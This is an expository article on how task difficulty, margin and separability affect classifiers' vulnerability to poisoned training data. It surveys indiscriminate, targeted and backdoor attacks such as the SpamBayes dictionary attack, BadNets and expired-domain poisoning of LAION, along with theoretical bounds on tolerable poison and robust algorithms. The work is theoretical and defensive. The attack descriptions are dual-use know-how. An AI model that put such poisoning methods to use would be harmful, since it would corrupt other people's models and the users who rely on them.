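# How the difficulty of a learning task affects its vulnerability to poisoned training data: margin, separability and the limits of attack

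## Poisoned training data, and what it means for a task to be easy

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds, replaces or relabels some of a machine-learning model's training examples to change what the trained model does. An attacker who controls a few per cent of the data can ruin one classifier and barely affect another. The difficulty of the task may explain the difference. A few false examples should hardly matter if two classes look nothing alike, but they might do serious damage if the classes are hard to tell apart. Testing this explanation takes care, because "easy" covers several properties that need not occur together.

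In supervised classification, a learner receives examples, each an input paired with a label. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses pictures labeled "cat" or "dog". The learner receives each input as a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or word counts. Training searches a class of candidate rules for the one with the smallest total loss on the examples, where the loss is a number that measures how badly a rule does on an example. The simplest loss counts mistakes. A rule that makes few mistakes on a large sample will probably make few on new inputs from the same source, provided no one has tampered with the sample.

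Often nobody can vouch for that. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each word by how often it turns up in spam and in legitimate mail. An organisation that retrains such a filter every week on all its incoming mail lets any stranger with an email account write part of the training set. The researchers composed messages containing an entire English dictionary. These messages were spam and entered the training set as spam, quite truthfully, but after retraining the ordinary words in them looked suspicious and the filter began to reject legitimate mail. About a hundred such messages in a training set of 10,000 left most users with no reason to keep the filter on. (The 1% flatters the attack a little. The messages were enormous, and at 2% of the mail they already held more than six times as many words as everything else in the training set.)

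Outsiders can also tamper with much bigger datasets. Image datasets for large models are often lists of web addresses, and some of the domains expire. According to research cited in *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, anyone who bought the expired domains could have controlled 0.01% of a dataset such as LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

The poisoning rate, η, is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Papers calculate it in two ways. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones, while *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides by the size of the whole training set. The difference is negligible at low rates but grows as the rate rises. Adding three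 poisoned examples to a hundred clean ones gives 3% by the first method and 2.9% by the second, while adding fifty gives 50% and 33%.

### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker can do

The dictionary attack is indiscriminate, meant to raise the error on everything. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this "availability poisoning" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, since the victim ends up without a usable system. A targeted attack is meant to change the prediction on one chosen test example. Nelson and colleagues tested a version of this too, imagining a contractor who wants to hide a rival's bid and therefore sends spam full of the rival's company, product and staff names. With 300 attack messages, guessing only 30% of the words in the target email was enough to change the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. A subpopulation attack falls between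 the two and raises the error on one group, such as all records that share certain features.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data. The first, BadNets (2017), put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch and handled other images normally. The victim can usually detect an indiscriminate attack from the drop in accuracy, but targeted attacks and backdoors leave overall accuracy roughly unchanged.

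Attackers differ in their powers as well as their goals. Some can only flip labels. Others can insert new examples but not touch the existing ones, or can replace existing examples outright. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) treats replacement as the general case, with label flips and small edits to the inputs as special cases. A clean-label attacker can't control labels and must use correctly labeled examples, as the spammers did. Researchers study targeted attacks mostly under this restriction because the attack is too easy without it. NIST points out that the attacker would only need to insert a few examples with the wrong label. Inserted examples must also be admissible. For instance, pixel values have to lie between 0 and 1, and a victim may discard anything far from the bulk of the data. The examples that meet such limits form the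 constraint set, whose size will matter a good deal. Researchers usually make the generous assumption that the attacker knows all of the clean data and the full training method.

Theorists call their versions of these attackers noise models. The mildest is random classification noise, which involves no attacker and flips each label independently with probability η below one half. A rule with true error *R* then disagrees with the noisy labels at an expected rate of η + (1 − 2η)*R*. This rate rises with *R*, so a better rule still has a lower expected error on the noisy labels, and with enough data a learner can identify it despite the noise.

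This no longer holds when an attacker chooses which labels to flip. Diochnos gives an example in which the inputs fall into many small groups and a rule can assign any label to each group, so training amounts to a majority vote within each group. An attacker picks groups that together hold 10% of the data and flips slightly more than half the labels in each. The trained rule then gets all of those groups wrong. Flipping slightly more than 5% of the labels therefore causes an error of 10%, whereas random flips at the same rate would have no effect in the long run.

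Most proofs about poisoning assume one of three adversarial models. Under adversarial label noise, the attacker can flip labels but cannot change inputs. Under malicious noise, the attacker gains control of each example with probability η and can replace it with any input and label. Under nasty noise, also called bounded contamination, the attacker sees the entire clean sample before choosing which fraction η of the examples to replace.

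Nasty noise is at least as hard to withstand as malicious noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) resolves the open question of how much harder it is for algorithms that run in reasonable time. If the algorithm has to cope with every possible distribution of inputs, the two models are essentially equivalent. If the distribution is fixed in advance, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are tasks that efficient algorithms can learn with malicious noise at some rate η but not with nasty noise at even a thousandth of that rate. A guarantee against malicious noise for one well-behaved distribution therefore may not hold against an attacker who chooses which examples to corrupt.

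Poisoning differs from an adversarial example attack, where the attacker leaves training alone and alters an input at test time, for instance by changing an image too slightly for a human to notice. A targeted poisoner alters the training data but, as Xu and colleagues stress, cannot change the test input. A backdoor attack involves both stages, since the attacker poisons the training data to make the model respond to a pattern and must then include that pattern in the test input.

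### Halfspaces, margins and sample sizes

Much of the theory concerns the simplest useful classifier, the halfspace. It multiplies each number in the input *x* by its weight in *w*, adds the products and an offset *b*, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total, *w*·*x* + *b*. Geometrically, a flat boundary (a hyperplane) divides the input space in two, and each side gets one label.

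Minimising the number of mistakes directly is awkward, so in practice people minimise a smoother stand-in. Support vector machines, a standard way of fitting halfspaces, use the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*)}, where *y* is the label, usually with a penalty on large weights. For an example with label +1, the loss is 0 when the total *w*·*x* + *b* is 2, 0.5 when it is 0.5, 4 when it is −3, and 100 when it is −99. Because the loss has no upper limit, one poisoned example far out on the wrong side can pull on the boundary as hard as many honest examples near it, so it matters which points the constraint set allows.

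The margin γ is the smallest distance from any clean example to the boundary, with inputs scaled to length at most 1. Suya and colleagues measure separability by comparing the distance between the two class averages along the direction *w* with the standard deviation within the classes along the same direction. A single example can set the margin but can hardly move a class average.

Sample complexity is the number of clean examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives the classic bound for a finite list of *H* candidate rules, one of which is perfect: (ln *H* + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for an error of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ. With a thousand rules, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the bound is about 990 examples.

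There are infinitely many halfspaces, so the VC dimension replaces ln *H* as the measure of richness. It is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. Halfspaces in *d* dimensions have VC dimension *d* + 1. Learning a halfspace over ten thousand pixels may therefore take far more data than learning one over two measurements.

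### Four meanings of "easy"

People call a task easy when a trained classifier makes few errors on clean data, when the margin is wide, when the classes lie far apart relative to their spread, or when a few examples are enough to learn it. These properties often occur together, but they don't have to.

In two example tasks, each input is a single number between −1 and 1, and the correct label is its sign. In Task A, the positive class has 49 examples at 0.8 and one at 0.01. In Task B, the positive examples are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1. In both tasks, the negative examples are the mirror image of the positive ones.

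| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible clean error | 0 | 0 |
| Margin | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Distance between class averages, divided by spread | 14.2 | 5.2 |
| Worst error after one example of each class, with the boundary halfway between them | 1% | 12.5% |

Tasks A and B have the same clean error. B is twenty times easier when measured by margin, but A is easier when measured by separability and takes fewer examples to learn. Deleting A's two stray examples raises its margin from 0.01 to 0.8 but barely changes the averages. Swapping the strays' labels instead leaves A with no margin at all, though a rule can still classify 99% of the examples correctly.

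Now add an attacker. In Task A, someone who can push the boundary a short way, from 0 to 0.02, gains one stray, or 1% of the data. To do serious damage overall they would have to drag it all the way past 0.8. For an indiscriminate attacker the tiny margin is close to irrelevant, while for a targeted attacker who happens to want that stray it is exactly the weak spot. (Some proofs deal with such loners by adding to the margin a "dense pancake" condition, which requires that nearly every clean point have plenty of others in a thin slab around it.)

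A task that can be learned from few examples might also be harder to poison. If ten clean examples are enough, a training set of 10,000 can be split into a thousand separate batches, each large enough to learn the task, and an attacker who plants a hundred bad examples can spoil at most a hundred of those batches.

### How to measure the damage

One can measure the damage from a poisoning attack by the final error on clean test data, by the rise in error over a model trained without poison, or by comparing that rise with the poisoning rate η. Suya and colleagues call an attack effective only if the rise exceeds η. The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two datasets, as their results show for support vector machines trained with poison equal to 3% of the clean training set. On Adult, a set of census records, the error rose from 21.5% to 24.7%. On Dogfish, a set of photographs of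 dogs and fish, it rose from 0.8% to 8.7%. Adult has a much higher final error, even though the attack raised the error more on Dogfish.

When the task was telling handwritten sixes from nines, poisoning raised the error by 2.7 points, less than on Adult, but from a base of 0.3%, so the classifier made ten times as many mistakes as before. For a malware detector, that ratio might matter more than the rise in points. Comparing the rise with η doesn't give a clear answer either. Adult's error rose by 3.2 points, just above the 3% line, yet Suya and colleagues group it with the robust datasets. That seems sensible, but it shows that the line is a weak test of robustness.

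A single prediction has no error rate, so researchers measure attacks on it by how often they succeed or by the smallest η at which they can succeed. The success rate depends heavily on which targets the researchers draw, and Xu and colleagues object that an average over random targets lumps the easy ones in with the hard. The smallest η avoids this problem but is difficult to compute. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved that it is NP-complete to determine how much tampering a dataset can withstand before a given prediction changes, even for halfspaces and an attacker who can only change labels. No known method solves this problem quickly in every case, so in practice researchers compute bounds instead.

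We therefore have to ask whether ease protects a task from poisoning at all and, if so, which kind of ease protects against which attack. A wide margin might protect against an attacker who flips labels but not against one who inserts distant points. Well-separated classes might keep the overall error low but still let an attacker control the prediction on a single example with little effort.

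## Worst-case proofs: the error that no learner can avoid

Theorists began by asking how much tampering any learner could withstand, no matter how large its sample. Leslie Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985, a year after setting out the standard model of learning from examples, and suspected that learning was feasible only at very low rates of such noise. Kearns and Li proved him largely right in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, a 1988 conference paper that appeared in a journal in 1993. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution of the clean data and the learner's internal state, though the proof uses hardly any of these advantages.

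### Two rules and one rare case

Diochnos gives the simplest version of the argument. It uses two inputs, a common one, *u*, and a rare one, *v*, and two candidate rules. Both rules label *u* positive, but only the first labels *v* positive. The rules could be two checklists that are identical except that the second has an extra item. Then *u* passes every item, while *v* fails only the extra one.

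A share ε of the clean examples are *v* and the rest are *u*. The learner has to get its error below ε, so it must label *v* correctly. Whenever the attacker gains control of an example, which happens with probability η, they submit *v* with the wrong label. The learner then receives

- *u* with its correct label, with probability (1 − η)(1 − ε)
- *v* with its correct label, with probability (1 − η)ε
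- *v* with the wrong label, with probability η.

Honest and poisoned copies of *v* are equally common when (1 − η)ε = η, which means η = ε/(1 + ε), or ε = η/(1 − η). At that rate, half the copies of *v* are positive and half are negative, whichever rule is true. The training data follow the same distribution in both cases, so a larger sample does not help. If a learner labels *v* correctly 95% of the time when the first rule is true, it labels *v* wrongly 95% of the time when the second is true. An attacker who controls more than this share of the data can produce the same distribution by submitting honest examples with the surplus.

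At η = 3%, the unavoidable error is 0.03/0.97, or about 3.1%. Out of 10,000 training examples, the attacker supplies about 300. The other 9,700 are clean and include about 300 copies of *v*. The training set therefore contains about 300 copies of *v* with each label, and whichever label the learner predicts for *v* may be wrong for 3.1% of clean inputs.

Kearns and Li's proof uses four inputs because their learner requests positive and negative examples separately, so the attacker has to disguise both streams. It gives the same threshold. As a rule of thumb, they write, a learner that must be 90% accurate can tolerate less than about 10% bad examples (more precisely, 9.1%). Random label flips at a rate below one half don't limit accuracy in this way, because they affect *u* and *v* equally.

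### Learners that reach the limit

A learner can roughly achieve this limit by choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the poisoned data. In the example above, the true rule disagrees with at most the 300 poisoned examples, so the chosen rule makes at most 300 mistakes. In the worst case, all 300 are on clean examples, and 300 out of 9,700 is again 3.1%. The finite sample adds a little to this error. Kearns and Li proved a looser version of this result, in which the method succeeds if η is below ε/4.

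Suya and colleagues measured a loss of almost eight points for a support vector machine on the photographs of dogs and fish, with 3% of poison. By the same count, a learner that minimised mistakes could lose at most about three points with enough data. The extra damage must therefore come from the training method or the limited sample.

More data can bring a learner closer to the limit but never past it. Suppose the noise rate is Δ below the limit of ε/(1 + ε), and let *V* be the VC dimension of the class of rules. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1999) proved that a learner then needs on the order of ε/Δ² + *V*/Δ examples, up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 5% and *V* = 10, that comes to about 1,500 examples if Δ is one percentage point and 60,000 if it is a tenth of a point. A richer class of rules requires more examples,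 but the limit is the same for every class in which two rules agree on one input and differ on another.

Sample complexity matters more directly when computing time is limited. Kearns and Li showed how to convert an efficient algorithm that learns from *m* clean examples into one that tolerates malicious noise at a rate of about (ln *m*)/*m*. At that rate, a batch of *m* examples contains no poison with probability (1 − η)^*m*, or roughly 1/*m*. A learner that trains on several times *m* batches will probably get at least one clean batch, and it can keep whichever rule disagrees least with further data. Up to a constant factor, the tolerable rate is about 4.6% for a task that takes 100 examples to learn and 0.09% for one that takes 10,000. Tasks that need fewer examples therefore tolerate more poison under this method, but the guarantee doesn't cover other methods. Blanc and colleagues extended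 the result to nasty noise in 2025.

Learners that see only one class tolerate much less poisoning. Suppose a detector trains only on normal behaviour, and there are *t* rare inputs, one of which is abnormal. The attacker presents the abnormal input as normal, just as often as each of the other *t* − 1 appears, so the learner cannot tell which one is abnormal. Because the genuine rare inputs have a total probability of ε in the clean data, the attacker needs to control only about ε/(*t* − 1) of the training data. For checklists drawn from 101 yes-or-no items and a target error of 10%, Kearns and Li's limit is 0.1%, about ninety times lower than for a learner that sees both classes. In this setting a richer class of rules does lower the limit, since *t* can be at least as large as the VC dimension.

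### Randomised predictions and stronger attackers

The basic argument assumes the learner commits to one answer for *v*. If it tosses a coin each time, it is wrong about *v* only half the time, and its error falls to ½·η/(1 − η), or 1.55% at η = 3%. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no learner can do better. Achieving this minimum is much harder in general than in the example, because the learner doesn't know in advance which inputs are in dispute. They achieved it only with samples larger than the set of all possible inputs. With samples of reasonable size, they reached six sevenths of η/(1 − η).

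*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) closed this gap with an algorithm that assigns each input a probability of receiving a positive label. For every candidate rule, the same probabilities must keep the expected number of mistakes on training examples that fit the rule to at most half the number of examples that don't. If an attacker has poisoned 300 of 10,000 examples, at most 300 fail to fit the true rule. The algorithm therefore makes at most 150 expected mistakes on the 9,700 clean examples (1.55%), without identifying the true rule. Blanc proved that suitable probabilities always exist and that the algorithm can build them by averaging majority votes among seven rules. The number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to the VC dimension.

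Older work also expresses this floor as a noise rate, η = 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which is ε = ½·η/(1 − η) solved for η. For a target error of 3%, the threshold noise rate is 5.7% with randomised predictions and 2.9% without.

Blanc points out that the higher error floor depends on a single input that occurs very often. If no input is that common, the learner can make its random choice for each input in advance and keep the results, which gives a fixed rule with nearly the same error. Few photographs or emails recur exactly, so the lower floor probably applies to them.

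A nasty attacker, who chooses which examples to corrupt, can do more damage. Replacing a correctly labeled copy of *v* with a wrongly labeled one both removes a correct label and adds a wrong one. If 600 of 10,000 examples are *v*, changing 300 of their labels leaves equal numbers of correct and wrong labels, and a learner that gives a fixed answer for *v* risks an error of 2η. Since this attacker only has to flip labels, the same lower bound applies to adversarial label noise. The following table gives the lowest error that a learner can guarantee, apart from sampling error, at η = 3%.

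| Attacker | Fixed answers | Randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) = 3.1% | ½·η/(1 − η) = 1.55% |
| Nasty noise, distribution of inputs unknown | 2η = 6% | 1.5η = 4.5% |
| Nasty noise, distribution of inputs known | 2η = 6% | η = 3% |
| Adversarial label noise | 2η = 6% | η = 3% |

A 2025 result by Blanc and colleagues connects the first two rows. A learner that works for every distribution and has error τ under malicious noise can be converted into one with error of about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. A τ of 3.1% gives 6%, and a τ of 1.55% gives 4.5%. The third row shows how much knowledge of the clean inputs helps. A trustworthy sample of unlabeled inputs is enough, so a victim who can't verify any labels may still be able to lower the minimum error.

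Most of these figures ignore computing time. Finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in the worst case, and there is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can learn noisy halfspaces well for every distribution. Efficient algorithms therefore rely on assumptions about the clean inputs. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, reached 2η + ε under nasty noise, where ε is now an excess that the user can make arbitrarily small. The result covers a broad family of known distributions, including Gaussians, and any rules that low-degree polynomials approximate well. A single distant point can make a polynomial's loss as large as the attacker wants, so the algorithm first removes points at which some polynomial takes values too large for the assumed distribution, then fits a polynomial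 to the remaining data.

In September 2026, Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues reached an error of η + ε with randomised predictions under essentially the same assumptions (*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*). Their algorithm is efficient only in a qualified sense, because for a halfspace on Gaussian data in *d* dimensions, the running time grows roughly as *d* to the power 1/ε², an exponent of around 100 at ε = 0.1.

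### Rare cases and wide margins

None of these formulas includes the distance between the classes, but easy tasks may still be safer than hard ones. The proofs show that for every learner there is some task on which the attacker can force this much error. They use an unusual task that includes a rare kind of input, with a clean mass of about η, whose label the learner can't work out from the rest of the data. The learner has to guess on these rare inputs, though its overall accuracy falls only slightly. A task with no such inputs might be much more robust.

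A wide margin seems to let a learner rule them out. In Task B from the previous section, where the positive examples start at 0.2, about 3.1% of the clean data lie between 0.2 and 0.25. An attacker who controls 3% of the training set can add negative examples there until the labels balance, and the learner can no longer tell from the labels alone whether the true boundary is at 0 or at 0.25. But a boundary at 0.25 would have clean examples right next to it on both sides, so a learner that knows the margin is 0.2 can reject it.

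In two dimensions, however, the attacker can get around this defence. Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, puts the clean data in two clusters, a large "anchor" and a small "wedge". For example, the anchor could be a disc of radius 0.1 around (0.6, 0.6) and the wedge a disc of the same size around (0.6, −0.6). One candidate rule labels points by the sign of the first coordinate and the other by the sign of the second. Both label the anchor positive, but only the first labels the wedge positive. Under either rule, every clean point is at least 0.5 from the boundary, a margin two and a half times as wide as Task B's.

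If the wedge holds about 3% of the clean data, the attacker can add wrongly labeled points there until the labels balance, just as with *v*. Li proved that no algorithm can then guarantee an expected error below ½·η/(1 − η), the same bound as without a margin. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the margin, although Li conjectures that the noise rate at which learning breaks down completely does.

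The wedge is vulnerable although it lies far from the boundary, unlike the strays in Task A. The anchor leaves the boundary free to swing through a right angle, and only the wedge's own labels settle where it should be. (The dense pancake condition excludes this example, since a thin slab through the wedge, parallel to the first axis, contains only the wedge's 3% of the data.)

The attack requires a small wedge. Li treats the data as a mixture of *K* equally large clusters, which may overlap. Each cluster is convex and separated from the boundary by a margin, so it lies entirely on one side. Two rules that both have a margin therefore agree or disagree on whole clusters, and if they differ at all, they differ on at least 1/*K* of the clean data. The attacker can balance the labels only if this minimum share is at most η/(1 − η), so *K* must be at least (1 − η)/η. At η = 3%, this takes 33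 clusters, 32 in the anchor and one as the wedge.

With ten separate clusters of equal size, the same attacker would fail. In a training set of 10,000, each cluster would contain about 970 correctly labeled examples and at most about 300 false ones, so a majority vote within the cluster would give the right answer. Li's lower bound on error therefore doesn't apply to a task that consists of a few large, compact groups. It may still apply to a task with many small groups, even if all of them lie far from the boundary, provided that some rule with a margin can change the label of one small group without changing the others.

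## Proofs that use a margin alone

The hinge loss is convex: its graph is bowl-shaped, so a computer can find the lowest point by moving downhill. Unlike a count of mistakes, a convex loss depends on an example's distance from the boundary as well as its label. The margin therefore plays a role that it did not play in the worst-case proofs.

### A balance of pulls

Suppose the boundary must pass through the origin, so that an input *x* has the score *w*·*x*, and training starts with all weights at zero. Every example then has a hinge loss of 1, and the first gradient step adds the same small multiple of *yx* to *w* for each example. Let *u* be the unit vector perpendicular to the true boundary, pointing to the positive side. A clean example at the margin moves *w* along *u* by γ times that multiple. An attacker can insert an input of length 1 that lies along *u* and label it negative, which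 moves *w* in the opposite direction by 1 times that multiple.

If all the clean examples lie at the margin γ, their total pull equals that of the poisoned examples when (1 − η)γ = η, so the threshold for the poisoned fraction is η = γ/(1 + γ). This is about 9% for γ = 0.1 and 1% for γ = 0.01. In a training set of 10,000 with a margin of 0.1, 9,000 clean examples pull with a total strength of 900, so 1,000 poisoned examples, with a total strength of 1,000, outweigh them.

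A construction in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) has the same threshold. Its inputs lie on a line, so *w* is a single number, with the clean examples at γ and −γ and the wrongly labeled ones at 1 and −1. If the loss falls as *w* moves below zero, its lowest point is below zero because the graph is bowl-shaped, and the classifier gets every clean example wrong. This holds for any convex loss that falls as a score moves from zero toward the correct side, since only the slope at zero matters. Without a lower limit on the margin, γ can be as small as we like and the threshold approaches zero. For any poisoning rate, however low, there is therefore a task on which every such loss fails almost completely, even though a single boundary separates the clean classes.

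Attackers with fewer powers pull less strongly. If all the clean inputs lie at γ and −γ, flipping a label produces a pull of only γ, and the attacker has to flip half the labels. An attacker who must label every example correctly can't pull against *u* at all, but may still be able to change a single prediction.

The margin also understates the clean pull, which depends on the average distance from the boundary. In Task A from the first section, the margin is 0.01 but the average distance is 0.78. If the boundary is fixed at 0 and only its direction can change, the attacker needs 44% of the training set rather than the 1% calculated from the margin. Under the same condition, the attacker needs only 37.5% in Task B, where the margin is 0.2 but the average distance is 0.6.

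### A direction that few examples settle

On a line, all the clean examples influence the learner in the same direction. In two dimensions, the attacker can pick a direction in which only a few of them have influence, which lowers the threshold by a further factor of ε.

Long and Servedio (2011), in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, put a share 2ε of the clean data approximately at (γ, 0) and the rest at (0, 1). All the clean data is labelled positive, and the true boundary is tilted so that both groups lie at distance γ from it. The large group's first coordinate is zero, so only the small group pushes the first weight up, with a total strength of about 2εγ. The attacker places negative examples at (1, 0). Once their share exceeds 2εγ, the first weight turns negative and the classifier misclassifies the whole small group, for an error of 2ε.

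With γ = 0.01, ε = 5% and 10,000 training examples, the small group has about 1,000 members and a total pull of 10. Eleven poisoned examples are enough to make a hinge-loss learner misclassify a tenth of the clean data. A learner that minimised mistakes would have no trouble here, because the true rule disagrees with eleven examples and the corrupted one with about a thousand. (The clean data are all positive, so a learner that could shift the boundary might simply label everything positive. Adding a mirror image of every point, with the opposite label, removes this way out.)

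The small group resembles Li's wedge, where the attacker needed as many false examples as honest ones to confuse every possible learner. Against a learner that minimizes a convex loss, false examples numbering γ times the honest ones are enough.

Long and Servedio's theorem sets η at 16εγ, which leaves room for chance variation in the sample. It also places half of the poison at (0, 1), with negative labels, so that the loss has a minimum. For any ε and γ up to 1/8 and any sample size, there is a task on which a learner that minimises a given convex loss reaches error ε with a probability of at most e^(−*c*/γ), where *c* is a constant. Adding the usual penalties on large weights doesn't help. Like the simple balance of pulls, the result shows that a convex loss can't tolerate more poison than a fixed multiple of εγ, although the multiple differs.

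### Limiting the weight of each example

*Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* (Servedio, 2003) had already given an algorithm with a guarantee of this order. The algorithm is based on boosting, which runs a weak learner (one that does only slightly better than guessing) many times on the same examples. Each run produces a rule, giving more weight to examples that the earlier rules got wrong, and the final classifier is a vote among the rules. Poison is dangerous for ordinary boosting because the rules keep misclassifying the false examples, so the weight on those examples keeps growing.

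Servedio explains the remedy with an example in which 1% of the training set is poisoned and the weak learner can tolerate 10%. If boosting can raise an example's weight to 20 times the average, the poison may reach 20% of the total weight, which is too much for the weak learner. Capping each weight at 10 times the average keeps the poison to at most 10%.

His algorithm, SmoothBoost, gives each example a raw weight between 0 and 1. The weight is 1 while the votes for the correct label fall short of a target, and it decreases as they exceed it. The algorithm stops when the average raw weight drops below ε/4. Any example that the vote still gets wrong has a raw weight of 1, so at that point the vote is wrong on less than a fraction ε/4 of the examples. Until then the average is at least ε/4, so no example ever has more than 4/ε times the average weight.

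The weak learner sets *w* to the average of all the vectors *yx* under the current weights. If poisoned examples carry at most γ/4 of the weight, the average still has a component of at least γ/2 along *u*, and the rule does better than guessing. Since boosting can multiply the poison's share of the weight by 4/ε, up to εγ/16 of the sample may be poisoned. Servedio halves this to allow for chance. At γ = 0.1 and ε = 5%, the guarantee covers a poisoning rate of about 0.016%, or 16 examples in 100,000, while Kearns and Li's limit is 4.8%. The constants are loose, but the algorithm works for every distribution with a margin, and it needs on the order of 1/(εγ)² examples, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the dimension.

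A stricter cap could not remove the factor ε, because Servedio proved that the cap could not be 64 times lower. A booster with such a cap would tolerate a poisoning rate of 2ε on a task with four possible inputs, which Kearns and Li had shown no learner can do. That task has the widest margin possible in the measure of length Servedio uses there, so the factor comes from rare inputs and not from the classes being too close together.

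Capped boosters also need more data. *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* (2024) reports that when a weak learner beats guessing by an advantage *a*, existing capped boosters need about 1/*a*² times as many examples as the weak learner. Without a cap, 1/*a* times as many are enough if computing time doesn't matter. For an advantage of 0.1, that is 100 times as many with a cap and 10 times as many without.

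The Perceptron tolerates the same amount of poison as SmoothBoost, up to a constant factor. It goes through the examples one by one and adds *yx* to *w* whenever it makes a mistake. Correcting a mistake on a clean example moves *w* at least γ towards *u*, while a poisoned example can move it back by 1. Each poisoned example can therefore cause about 1/γ further mistakes, or about 100 when γ = 0.01.

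### A learner on which poison cannot pull

The limit of εγ applies to learners that minimise a convex loss, and Long and Servedio found an efficient algorithm that slightly exceeds it. They kept the cap on weights but replaced the weak learner with one that draws its rules at random, without using the examples.

Half of all random directions lie within 90 degrees of *u*. A halfspace whose direction is drawn at random from this half classifies any given clean input correctly with probability at least ½ + γ/π. A majority vote among *k* such halfspaces has an advantage of order γ√*k*, because the expected lead in votes grows with *k* while the chance variation grows only with √*k*. But *k* random directions all lie within 90 degrees of *u* with probability only 2^(−*k*), so *k* can't be too large. Long and Servedio set *k* at about log(1/γ), draw many groups of *k* random halfspaces and keep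 the group that makes the fewest mistakes on the weighted examples. Poisoned examples can influence this choice, but a distant one counts no more than a near one.

The algorithm tolerates poison up to order εγ√log(1/γ). At γ = 0.01 the extra factor is only about 2, and Long and Servedio don't call the improvement large. It matters because it shows that εγ isn't a limit for efficient algorithms in general. The algorithm outputs a vote among many halfspaces, and Long and Servedio left open whether a single halfspace could do as well.

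### How the hinge loss compares with other convex losses

Ben-David and colleagues proved a guarantee for the hinge loss. They scale the true weights up until every clean example has a score of at least 1 on its correct side, which gives the vector *w* a length of 1/γ. Clean examples then have zero loss and a poisoned example has a loss of at most 1 + 1/γ, so the average loss is at most η(1 + 1/γ). The learner's chosen rule has a loss no higher than this, and each mistake adds a loss of at least 1, so its error rate is also at most η(1 + 1/γ), or 11% for γ = 0.1 and η = 1%. Setting this bound equal to ε and solving for η gives a tolerance of εγ/(1 + γ), which matches the threshold on the line when ε = 1.

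Ben-David and colleagues also proved that no convex loss can guarantee less than half this error. Their construction can be turned into a training set of 10,000 examples with a margin of 0.1:

- 9,400 positive examples at 0.1
- 500 negative examples at −0.1
- 100 poisoned examples at −1, labeled positive.

If the learner gives every input a score of 1, it labels everything positive, and the 500 negative examples each have a loss of 2, or 1,000 in total. Raising the weight from 0 to 1, while adjusting the offset so that the large group still has zero loss, reduces the loss on the negative examples by 100 but adds 110 on the poisoned ones. Minimizing the hinge loss therefore misclassifies the entire negative class, and 1% of poison causes an error of 5%. As in Long and Servedio's example, the damage falls on a small group, this time because misclassifying that group lowers the total loss.

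Some other convex losses are much worse. With a squared loss, a misclassified example's influence grows with its distance from the boundary, and the guaranteed error is at least of order η/γ². With an exponential loss, which some forms of boosting use, the error can grow exponentially in 1/γ. The logistic loss behaves much like the hinge loss when the margin is small.

Kernel methods, which map the inputs into a larger space and minimise a convex loss there, don't remove the problem either. *The complexity of learning halfspaces using generalized linear methods* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) shows that their error can still reach about η/γ, up to logarithmic factors, with any kernel and any convex loss. This result assumes that the number of examples is at most polynomial in 1/γ.

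More computing time can reduce the error. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) gives an algorithm that finds a halfspace with an error of about 1.01η, where η is the share of examples that violate the margin. Its running time grows roughly as 2 to the power 1/γ², an exponent of 100 at γ = 0.1 before constants and logarithms. The paper also proves, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, that no algorithm that must output a halfspace can run much faster and keep the error within a constant factor of η. Allowing an error of αη divides the exponent by α². The sample size stays at order 1/(εγ)², up to logarithmic factors, so the loss of a factor γ comes from the limit on computing time rather than a shortage of data.

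### Guarantees from the shape of the data

Other proofs drop the margin and assume that the clean inputs follow a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian. The logarithm of such a distribution's density is concave, so the density has a single peak and its tails fall at least exponentially. The proofs usually also assume that the distribution is isotropic, meaning that it is centred at the origin and has the same spread in every direction.

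*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) showed that an efficient algorithm can then tolerate malicious noise of order ε, with no factor of γ or *d*. The best earlier result for this family tolerated noise of order ε³ divided by a logarithmic factor. The assumption rules out Long and Servedio's small group, because two boundaries through the origin must disagree on a share of the data at least proportional to the angle between them, so an attacker can't rotate the boundary far by outweighing only a few honest examples.

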